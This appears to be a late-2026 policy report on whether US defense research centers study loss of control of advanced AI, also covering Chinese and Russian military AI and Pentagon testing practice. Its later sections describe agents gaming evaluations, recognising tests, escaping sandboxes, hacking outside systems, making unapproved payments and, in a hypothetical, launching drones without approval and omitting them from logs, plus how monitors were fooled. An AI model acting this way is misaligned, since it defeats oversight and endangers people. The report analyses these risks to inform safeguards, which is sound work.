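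CNA's pessimistic outlook for Russian research was a weak predictor of what Russian forces could field, because a country can put a commercial computer in a drone without having a leading research laboratory. Such drones still seem to be the exception. Wang and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that people flew most drones in the war manually and that the drones did not coordinate with one another.

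### China's "intelligentized" warfare

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), divide their modernization into three stages. Mechanization meant acquiring modern weapons, and informatization meant connecting those weapons and collecting their data. In the third stage, "intelligentization", AI is supposed to process the data, automate some weapons and help commanders decide faster. Xi Jinping, China's leader, set out this sequence in 2020 as the way to build a world-class military by mid-century.

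*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a CNA report, analyzed 52 articles by Chinese writers on intelligent warfare. The writers expected AI and autonomous machines to dominate future battlefields, but they also discussed human control and the weaknesses of AI. Pollpeter and Kerrigan called their analysis preliminary. Such articles are good evidence of what Chinese military thinkers debate, but not of what Chinese units do.

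Later writers have been more specific about how people and machines should work together. A PLA Daily article preferred having people plan and AI execute, according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025), which relied on another newspaper's account. Machines would analyze data and suggest actions, and commanders would make the final decisions. The article's reasons were that people can't see how an AI system reaches its answers, and that the system can't reflect on its decisions or take responsibility for them.

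Wang and colleagues found many other doubts. Chinese researchers lack real data on underwater operations and air combat, and are trying to fill the gap with simulated data. They worry that an enemy could deceive AI with fake signals, maps and videos, or exploit hidden weaknesses in its software. Even without enemy interference, a commander might end up in an "information cocoon", seeing only the explanations and options that the AI presents. Some researchers also worry that AI will make mistakes so unlike human ones that its users won't think to look for them.

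The PLA also uses the phrase "five incapables" to criticize officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy forces or deal with the unexpected. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees decision-support AI as a way to compensate for such weaknesses. This conflicts with its plan to rely on commanders as a safeguard, because an officer who can't judge a situation alone is unlikely to notice when an AI system's assessment is wrong. Some PLA researchers propose more training in AI, which would help officers understand the software but wouldn't necessarily improve their judgment in battle.

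### The Pentagon's 2025 assessment and later evidence

The Pentagon's December 2025 report, which mostly covers 2024, also describes a military whose plans are far ahead of its equipment. The PLA was still developing the theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare. At the 2024 Zhuhai Airshow, companies displayed launchers for drone swarms and a model of a two-seat fighter that could control accompanying drones. The Department of War judged that the AI features on show were either hopes for the future or modest capabilities for narrow tasks. The advertised uncrewed systems generally still needed people to enter fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or give them a lot of other help.

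The Pentagon saw more progress in civilian AI. A shortage of advanced chips still held Chinese developers back in 2024, but their language models were catching up with American ones. The PLA has arrangements to use commercial and university research, so its forces could improve quickly once they find a use for these models.

The procurement requests show how widely the PLA is experimenting. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft simultaneously at distances of over 200 miles. Other requests sought software to predict social unrest, detect ships and submarines, or create deepfakes. Wang and colleagues found reports of Chinese units using AI in logistics, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of machines. Secrecy could explain some of that difference. Nouwens (2025) concluded in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*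 that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far AI has spread through China's forces.

### Do rivals accept more risk?

Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote a claim that China may be less bound by testing requirements than the United States. If so, China could field new AI sooner. People who make this argument often conclude that the Pentagon should hurry too.

Some evidence supports the claim. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, analyzes 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, in which experts worried that the PLA's standards and testing were not robust enough. Defense One (2025) described a strike system from the Chinese arms maker Norinco as an example of autonomous capabilities that "blur the line between human oversight and machine execution". But most of this evidence is matched by similar evidence against the claim.

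| Subject | Evidence that rivals accept more risk | Evidence that they are cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese testing | Chinese experts consider it too weak | The same experts have misgivings about using untrustworthy AI |
| Chinese command | Norinco's system reportedly blurs human oversight | PLA Daily wants commanders to make final decisions |
| Chinese schedules | Many AI projects have three to six months to finish | Most have small budgets, which suggests prototypes |
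| Loss of control and escalation | Journals from 2024 and 2025 paid them little attention | PLA Daily discussed both in 2023 |
| Russian missile strikes | The defense ministry wants AI to assign them without people | A common view among military writers favors keeping an operator |
| Russian nuclear forces | Perimeter automates part of a retaliatory launch | A human crew probably still has a role |

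The complaints about Chinese testing are the best evidence for the claim, but poor testing is different from a willingness to take risks. A general who knows that a drone misidentifies one target in ten and fields it anyway has accepted a risk. Another general might field the same drone because the testers never found the problem. Civilians would be in equal danger, but the second general might have chosen differently with better tests. The United States would gain little by copying that haste, since its drones could fail in the same way.

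The claim is also a comparison, so it depends on how much risk the United States accepts. A Chinese analyst could cite Defense Secretary Hegseth's statements in favor of buying weapons and adopting AI faster to argue that the Americans are the reckless ones. Scholars at China's National University of Defense Technology have already warned that autonomous weapons would make a "hegemonic country", evidently the United States, more willing to intervene abroad. Such warnings may be sincere, but they are also useful as propaganda.

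CNA's research therefore doesn't establish whether Russia or China knowingly accepts more risk from unreliable AI. Officers who favor human control in journal articles might give it up under pressure in a war, so the articles don't prove that either country is careful. To settle the question, analysts would need test results, accident reports and the rules for approving a weapon, which militaries seldom publish. Wang and colleagues suggest watching Chinese exercises for signs of progress in collecting data. Exercises could also show how much error the PLA tolerates, if outsiders could see whether a unit stops using target-recognition software that has mistaken a fishing boat for a warship.

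## Do the centers study loss of control of advanced AI?

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system. Software that mistakes a fishing boat for a warship is unreliable, but the unit using it can still switch it off. The four centers have published a great deal about unreliable machines, but limited searches found no study by IDA or CNA that is mainly about loss of control.

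People also use "losing control" for problems that need different remedies. The table separates three of these problems, using the example of an imaginary headquarters where an AI agent plans patrols for armed drones and an officer must approve each flight.

| Problem | Example | Can people still stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon malfunctions | A drone's recognizer takes a bus for a tank | Yes, once somebody notices |
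| An operator can't intervene in time | The drone fires three seconds after its alert, but the operator needs ten seconds to check the picture | Not before the shot |
| A capable model acts against its instructions | The agent gets flights started sooner by skipping the officer, and leaves them out of the log | Perhaps not, because the agent is getting around the check |

More testing helps with a faulty recognizer, and a longer delay before firing helps the operator. Neither would help with the agent, because the drones and the screens are working properly. Most of the centers' research on human control concerns malfunctions and operators who intervene too late or not at all, as in the Patriot shootdowns.

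The problem with the agent is an example of misalignment. Mitre (2025) described the extreme case to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed people across a wide variety of mental tasks. A misaligned AGI might resist being turned off, because it couldn't reach its objective once shut down.

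*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic cases into those where people could regain control only through extreme sacrifices and those where they could not regain it at all. For example, the Pentagon might stop a rogue agent on one military network by shutting the network down for a week. If the agent had copied itself to computers in 50 countries, people might be unable to remove it. Gruetzemacher argues that governments have to prepare for such cases by limiting what an AI system could attack.

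Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* says that policymakers have to act without a shared, usable understanding of what "loss of control" means. A center could therefore do relevant work under another name, such as "controllability", the word used in the White House's June 2026 memorandum, and a search for the usual terms would miss it.

### What the four centers have published

Three web searches for IDA's work, using the terms "loss of control", "misalignment", "deception", "artificial general intelligence" and "frontier AI", found no IDA study of loss of control. One search for CNA's work on frontier AI and artificial general intelligence found only a short description of its AI center. These results are weak evidence that the two centers haven't studied the subject, because the searches didn't cover the centers' own catalogs, which may list documents missing from a web index.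 The searches also didn't cover Lincoln Laboratory or the SEI, so the examples below can't show that those two have ignored the subject.

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) has relevant skills. Besides red-teaming, its statement of its AI work lists statistical analysis of models' failures and interpretability analysis, which examines how a model arrives at its outputs. An analyst with those skills could look inside the patrol-planning agent for signs that it recognizes the approval rule and is avoiding it. IDA also uses frontier AI in wargames, but as a planning tool rather than the subject of study.

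Red teams usually play an outside attacker. To study loss of control, a red team would instead give the agent an ordinary task, with no attacker, and see whether the agent ever bypassed the officer. IDA does not say whether it runs such tests, and it mentions neither misalignment nor AGI. Its statement is a brochure for government customers, so it is better evidence of what IDA could do than of what it has done.

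CNA (2025) describes its AI center even more briefly, saying that it helps officials plan, implement and evaluate their use of AI, which could include almost anything. CNA's clearest public position is still Larry Lewis's 2018 review, in which he judged the military risk from world-ending AI to be low.

In the Lincoln Laboratory paper *Large Language Models and Defense Strategy*, Hou and Lax (2026) reviewed research on language models in simulated conflicts and coalition planning. They found that models may default to aggressive or biased answers in ambiguous situations. They also warned of "cultural misalignment", which seems to mean that a model's assumptions fit some members of an alliance better than others. This is a different problem from a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend.

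Escalation is still a serious danger, since officers who act quickly on a model's aggressive advice could start a war that nobody wanted. But officers can reject the advice, so this would become loss of control only if they could no longer stop what the model was doing. Hou and Lax recommend rigorous checks on a model's output. These would also help against an agent that disobeys, provided the agent can't alter what the checkers see.

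The SEI's closest known work is its drone wargame, whose red team warned of an uncontrollable drone. But a broken radio could cause that, even without a capable model acting against its instructions.

Outsiders can't see classified or restricted work, so a center could have tested whether a frontier model deceives its supervisors and briefed an under secretary on the results without any public record.

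### RAND's work, and who paid for it

RAND, which also runs Pentagon study centers, has published much more on this subject. In Senate testimony in March 2025, RAND vice president Jim Mitre named five problems that AGI could create. It might give one country a decisive weapon, shift the balance of power, help amateurs build dangerous weapons, act as an independent force in the world, or make rival countries unstable as they race to build it. Loss of control falls under the problem of AI acting as an independent force. In a video that accompanied the testimony, Mitre urged the government to think through such a scenario in advance and have plans ready.

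RAND has also run exercises on how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same two-hour scenario, each with different participants playing the president's senior national security advisers. They first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide, with no known motive.

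The participants' preferred responses differed greatly depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. Some of these responses were incompatible, so the participants put great weight on finding the source quickly. Many thought that if AI agents had spread as far as the scenario described, an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, secure communications, and a plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down. This is close to Gruetzemacher's argument for preparing in advance.

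The exercise helps identify what officials would need to know in such a crisis. It can't show how likely the crisis is, because the designers wrote the spread of the agents into the scenario.

RAND started the exercises on its own initiative, and no Pentagon office commissioned the study. RAND paid for them with operating income and gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It does not name the Pentagon as a funder, though some of the operating income may have come from fees on government contracts.

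That answers the question for the exercises only. Mitre's testimony names no funder, and RAND does not count testimony as a research publication. RAND's other recent work includes the following:

- Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommend better protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a stronger safety culture among developers.
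- Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, consulted 24 experts on which laws and policies could best prevent disasters, including loss of human control.
- Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should make itself resilient enough to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whichever country gets there first.

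The exercises' funding can't establish who paid for these three, and RAND's web page for the last of them does not name a funder.

### The committee that Congress ordered

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the defense secretary to set up a committee on advanced AI, including AGI, by April 1, 2026. Senator Mike Rounds, who chaired the hearing where Mitre testified, had introduced a bill in July 2025 for a committee specifically on AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* reported that House and Senate negotiators then put the broader version into the annual defense bill.

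The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead the committee. Its other members include the services' second-ranking officers, four under secretaries and the head of the Chief Digital and AI Office. It has six tasks.

| Task | What the committee must examine |
|---|---|
| Policy for future systems | How the Pentagon should evaluate, adopt and govern AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI |
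| Forecasts | Which models and other technologies could lead to AGI, and when |
| Adversaries' plans | How rivals may use AI, and whether they are pursuing AGI |
| Effects on operations | What happens to commanders when general-purpose AI enters military networks |
| Strategy | Guardrails, oversight, money, staff and measurable goals |
| Defense | How to counter an adversary's advanced AI |

Section 1535 comes closest to addressing loss of control in the strategy task, which requires the committee to assess "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" through technical, policy or other controls. The section does not use the terms "loss of control" or "misalignment". The assessment could lead to a serious study of whether people could stop a capable model that acts against its instructions. But the committee could also meet the requirement by recommending an off switch for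 every system, without asking whether a model might find a way around it. The guardrails need to preserve human decision-making only "to the extent practical".

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public evidence by June 30 that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met, and further searches in December found nothing newer. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, since the law does not require it to announce the committee or its meetings.

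The law also provides no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the committee's busy members will pass the work to subordinates, who might write a report that satisfies Congress while postponing the difficult disagreements. The committee must meet at least once every three months, so it might meet only three or four times before the report is due.

That report must reach Congress by January 31, 2027, eight weeks from now. It can have a classified annex, but the Pentagon must publish the rest. The committee can then continue until the end of 2027 without having to report again. The law does not mention the four research centers, but it does not prohibit a member's office from hiring one.

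Members of Congress have mostly asked about China. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks requested a briefing on the committee within 60 days, according to his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He suggested that the committee study Chinese progress, secret data centers, sabotage, and whether AI could rapidly improve itself and give one country a lasting lead. He did not ask how the Pentagon would regain control of its own AI.

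The Pentagon's AI chief also had other priorities. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that the GenAI.mil website had 1.2 million users and had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents across the department. Many of these agents may be simple, since his examples include looking up laws and answering questions about the law of war. He also credited the department's AI and data systems with helping American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in a campaign against Iran. He did not mention the committee, AGI or loss of control, although the law makes him a committee member and its deadline had passed six weeks earlier. This omission doesn't prove that the committee had not met.

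In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan proposed in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) that Stanley's office run an "AGI Preparedness Initiative". The initiative would run wargames, prepare plans for a crisis, and define levels of AGI by abilities that include autonomy and strategic deception. Generals and admirals would learn about "safety, alignment, and control challenges" in military AI. Much of the amendment concerns competition with China, but it addresses misalignment more directly than section 1535 does.

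The White House has started a separate effort. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, among its leaders. At its first meeting in October, the group agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that one of the areas is "model control and accountability". The group has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to finish its work. Michael also sits on the Pentagon committee and oversees work by IDA and the SEI, so he is well placed to ask them for a study.

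### Why is there so little public work?

The simplest explanation is that no sponsor has asked the centers to study it. The current leaders of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, IDA's main sponsor, mainly want to get AI faster. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Hegseth described barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks" and gave a team the power to waive requirements not set by law. In his January 2026 strategy memo, he was willing to risk "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. The phrase may refer to agreement among offices as well as to AI behavior, but neither reading suggests much demand for research on loss of control.

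RAND's exercises support this explanation, since RAND could use donors' money to study a question that no Pentagon office had commissioned. Independent policy groups have also written about the subject. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), for example, is a working paper on the problems misaligned AI could create for national security. But Hegseth's priorities can't be the whole reason, because he took office in January 2025 and the searches found no IDA study from before then either.

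Secrecy surely hides some work, especially tests of particular models, whose weaknesses an enemy could exploit. It is a less convincing explanation for the whole gap, because the centers' general methods usually become public even when test results don't. If one of the centers had a large program on loss of control, some general paper about it would probably be public too. This is an inference from how the centers treat other subjects, and nobody outside the government can check it.

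A lack of expertise might also limit the centers. Many participants in RAND's exercises said that AI talent was concentrated in private companies, and that the government might need to partner with them to analyze a dangerous model. The companies also control access to their newest models, which could prevent a center from running some technical experiments but not from doing a policy study. RAND needed a scenario, a facilitator and a few dozen participants for its exercises, and both IDA and CNA have long experience of wargames or military operations.

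The people who order studies might doubt that the risk is real, though a recent survey suggests that such doubt is now much less common than in 2018, when Lewis expressed it and many officials probably agreed with him. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reports that nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department.

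Eighty-seven percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 percent. Of those who answered both relevant questions, 61 percent thought the risk of catastrophe was already at or above the level they considered acceptable.

More than 93 percent of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and people who choose that work may worry about AI more than their colleagues do. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. The phrase "outside human control" is broad. It could cover both an agent that resists shutdown and a military that gradually leaves more decisions to its software. The second possibility worried 39 percent of respondents.

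Even so, given the survey, it is hard to argue that the defense community as a whole dismisses the risk. The results also suggest why officials who take loss of control seriously might not pay for a study of it. The respondents ranked misuse by adversaries as the greatest threat to national security, and their main military worry was that AI would speed up decisions until commanders couldn't keep up. An official who believes there is a one-in-three chance of losing control of AI, but has money for only one study, could still choose to study a threat from an adversary, such as Chinese drones.

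## Does reliability testing help against loss of control?

The centers' work on reliability might help prevent loss of control, though its sponsors had other problems in mind. Defense testers usually assume that a system will behave in the field as it did in the test, that it won't fail deliberately, that they know roughly how people will use it, and that an operator can step in when something goes wrong. IDA's researchers found weaknesses in some of these assumptions for autonomous vehicles, and all four are weaker for frontier AI agents. Testing therefore gives much less assurance about how an agent will behave, but other parts of defense practice can still limit the damage.

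### Does it behave in the field as it did in the test?

Language models, unlike trucks, can often recognize a test and may behave differently during one. In some of Anthropic's tests for misalignment, its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10 percent for the previous version, according to CNAS. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. The 80 percent figure doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real work, since it might also suspect that real work is a test.

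Suppose, for example, that an agent breaks a rule in one real task out of 20 but never when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes 80 percent of tests. It will break the rule in one test out of 100. Passing 230 tests in a row would persuade testers that the agent is at least 99 percent reliable, and by the formula for the uncrewed truck, it has about a 10 percent chance of doing so. If it recognizes 98 percent of tests, that chance rises to about 79 percent, though it still breaks the rule in one real task out of 20.

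Anthropic's researchers have also trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared. These models passed standard safety tests and kept the fault through further safety training. The researchers planted the fault, so the experiment can't show how often such faults arise by accident.

### Does the system choose its failures?

Training doesn't reward a recognizer for mistaking a bus for a tank, so its errors aren't especially likely to occur where testers fail to look. But developers increasingly train AI agents by rewarding them for completed tasks, which also reinforces any shortcut that the scoring program misses. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI, described such cheating by OpenAI's o3 and other models in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) and thought it was a general phenomenon.

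In 2026, at least one in six apparent successes on METR's hardest tasks still involved cheating, according to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same setup. METR's estimate of what the model could do depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts.

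The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested on hacking tasks sometimes broke the rules or went beyond the task's scope. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and that the rate for one of them, GPT-5.4, was 14.1 percent. The measured rates are minimums because AISI's automated monitor can miss attempts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that when the models were asked about their behavior, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

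AISI's use of "cheating" doesn't imply an intent to deceive, and some models may have misunderstood the rules. The behavior still undermines the common safety argument that two checks will fail independently, which the truck's assurance case made about its two sensors. An agent that keeps trying until it gets past one check may also look for a way past the next, so designers can't safely multiply the two checks' failure rates.

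METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. None of this is evidence that agents are trying to seize power, and METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

### Do testers know how people will use it?

The truck's team could limit its claims to mapped roads in daylight, but a general-purpose agent accepts almost any request and can combine its tools in ways nobody listed. OpenAI's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) says that some failures appear only when models are exposed to the full range of real use, even after extensive testing.

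Testers can misjudge what a system will do even in their own tests. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, across ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to trick the maintainers of a public software project into accepting harmful code. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against real people. It had also turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

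Military work widens the range further. CNAS points out that developers have often trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while national security work can require secrecy, deception and force. A military model has to learn when these are authorized, and wars often produce situations that its training didn't cover.

### Can an operator step in?

An operator has to notice a problem before stepping in. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a security test. CNAS thinks OpenAI probably didn't know about the break-in until about a week after it happened, when Hugging Face described it publicly.

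OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. Most took place in May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one case from June, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September. AISI was much faster, containing its incident within about an hour of discovery, although the agents' activity had begun three days earlier.

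In early 2026, people could probably still have shut down a group of rogue agents once they knew about it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security measures. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months.

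### What carries over from defense testing?

Stated limits of use still help if something other than the agent enforces them. An agent can ignore an instruction to stay off the internet, but it will have more trouble if the network blocks the connection. OpenAI's models escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated, so testers also have to check the barriers. CNAS recommends exercises in which a red team gets the same access as the agent and tries to do harm without being detected. IDA and the SEI have experience with red teams.

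A METR researcher did something similar inside Anthropic, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Current models have to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so METR thinks they would find it very difficult to beat the same monitors.

Independent evaluators are especially useful when a model may mislead its own developer. Companies gave METR access voluntarily, and each could withdraw from METR's risk assessment without public notice. METR also let the companies redact private information, and it left out some unflattering claims it considered neither well supported nor important. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. By contrast, the law gives the Pentagon's operational testing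 office its role, and a manufacturer can't withdraw from an evaluation that is going badly. The Pentagon could require similar access in its contracts for AI models. The evaluators would also need funding. CNAS reports that the main US government center for evaluating frontier AI gets about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for AISI.

Incident reporting also applies to loss of control, but much of it is voluntary. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026 with six reports. A week later, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) described incidents that outside researchers had found and OpenAI had not disclosed. A bill introduced in Congress in June would require companies to report significant incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025)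 draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries and identifies choices legislators must make in writing such a law, including who has to report and whether they can stay anonymous.

Analysts also need a way to rank the reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers behavior seen only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in deployed systems. The AISI and Hugging Face incidents fit neither description well because they began in tests but reached other organizations.

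An assurance case for an agent could list "the agent recognized the tests" as a defeater for every claim based on how it behaved in tests. The team would then have to rely mainly on limits and records that the agent can't change.

### Hazard analyses of loss of control

STPA, the hazard analysis the SEI recommends, suits this problem because analysts can ask how a command might be unsafe before they know why a model would misbehave. Two recent papers by researchers outside the four centers apply it to loss of control, but they share an author, so they aren't fully independent support for the method.

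*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) presents a table of ways people could lose control of a system containing AI. In one, people recognize that they should switch the system off but depend on it too heavily to do so. In another, the AI acts faster than they can respond. The team tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chat messages and flags bomb threats, and found many of the entries relevant.

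In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) combined STPA with two related methods to study a coding agent inside a typical AI company. They found that published safety policies named someone who could expand an agent's use but nobody who could restrict it. A shutdown order could also arrive too late because a warning had waited in a queue or the company's procedure was slow. Even controls that work as designed could weaken gradually as managers grant exceptions, reviewers face more code than they can read, and new models arrive before anyone adjusts the monitors. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation alongside its code may check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging it independently.

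These findings are useful to the Pentagon, which also has to decide who may restrict an agent and how quickly. But Barrett and colleagues do not address how to align a model, and they leave out groups of interacting agents and systems that improve themselves. They also leave open whether their framework would work for artificial general intelligence. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, so they could not confirm that the problems occur in practice or rank them by likelihood and severity. Their method for finding gradual decline also assumes that nobody is deliberately evading the controls. An agent that adapts its behavior to escape monitoring would violate that assumption.

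### Is misalignment just another reliability problem?

People who think existing practice can handle misalignment can point to history. *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, traces the gaming of measures to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's writing in 1960 and criticizes METR for presenting it as new. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that aviation, nuclear power and medical devices have had accidents in which operators could not intervene in time, despite extensive testing. Engineers in those fields learned to contain failures they couldn't predict.

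Ordinary precautions also limited the damage in 2026. A human reviewer rejected the harmful code in the AISI incident, and security staff noticed unusual data leaving the network. Hugging Face canceled stolen credentials and repaired the flaws. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and attributes much of the difference between models to training. On this view, cheating is a defect that developers can reduce. CNAS acknowledges that some later models were more capable and better behaved.

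CNAS's March report nevertheless argues that misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability. It can develop during training without an enemy's involvement, and it may get worse as a model improves. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right, because its training had never distinguished between reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. More capability usually helps a system that makes random errors, but it will make a targeting system that has learned to seek the wrong targets better at finding them.

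Attempts to correct the problem can also hide it. If the Pentagon rejects models whose written reasoning reveals misconduct, developers may train them not to mention it. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was obvious. According to The Decoder, METR warned that much better behavior in a future model could be a bad sign, because the model might have learned to evade detection. With a truck, fewer breakdowns would be a sign of better reliability.

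AISI's finding about cheating rates doesn't refute CNAS, because the harm also depends on what a model can do when it cheats. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. CNAS therefore has the better argument about acceptance tests, which can't establish that a model with a good record has the right goal. Existing practice can still contain much of the damage, but only while the agent can't get around the barriers and monitors.

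### A planner that passes every test

The imaginary agent described earlier plans patrols for armed drones, and an officer must approve each flight. Suppose its developers rewarded it for starting patrols on time. In training and testing, officers always answered within a minute, so the agent never had to choose between starting on time and waiting for approval. It completed 500 test missions without breaking a rule. On the military network, the night officer sometimes takes 40 minutes to answer, and the agent starts a few flights without waiting.

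| Check | If the agent has only learned the wrong goal | If it also behaves better when it recognizes a test |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the acceptance tests | Misses the fault | Misses the fault |
| Test with officers who answer slowly | Probably finds it | May miss it |
| Ask the agent whether it followed the rule | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Read its written reasoning during real work | May reveal it | May reveal it, unless the agent leaves it out |
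| Carry out a hazard analysis | Identifies unapproved flights as a danger, but not whether they happen | Same |
| Compare the drones' own logs with signed approvals | Finds it after the first unapproved flight | Same, if the agent can't alter either record |
| Require a launch key that only the officer holds | Prevents the flight | Prevents it unless the agent gets around the lock |

The easiest improvement is to add a test in which officers are slow to approve, but someone has to think of it. The hazard analysis could prompt the idea, because analysts would ask what happens when an approval comes late.

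Comparing the logs works best if it covers every flight. Suppose the headquarters launches 20 flights a day and one in 100 has no approval. A program that checks every flight will find the first violation after about five days on average. An officer who checks one flight in 20 at random will take about 100 days, and by then about 20 armed drones will have flown without permission.

The launch key gives the most protection, but patrols will start late whenever the officer is busy. After a few weeks of complaints, a commander might let the agent launch routine patrols itself, and then patrols in bad weather or near the border. Each exception could seem reasonable on its own. Carlucci and colleagues describe this kind of gradual weakening, and the headquarters would need someone with the authority to revoke the exceptions.
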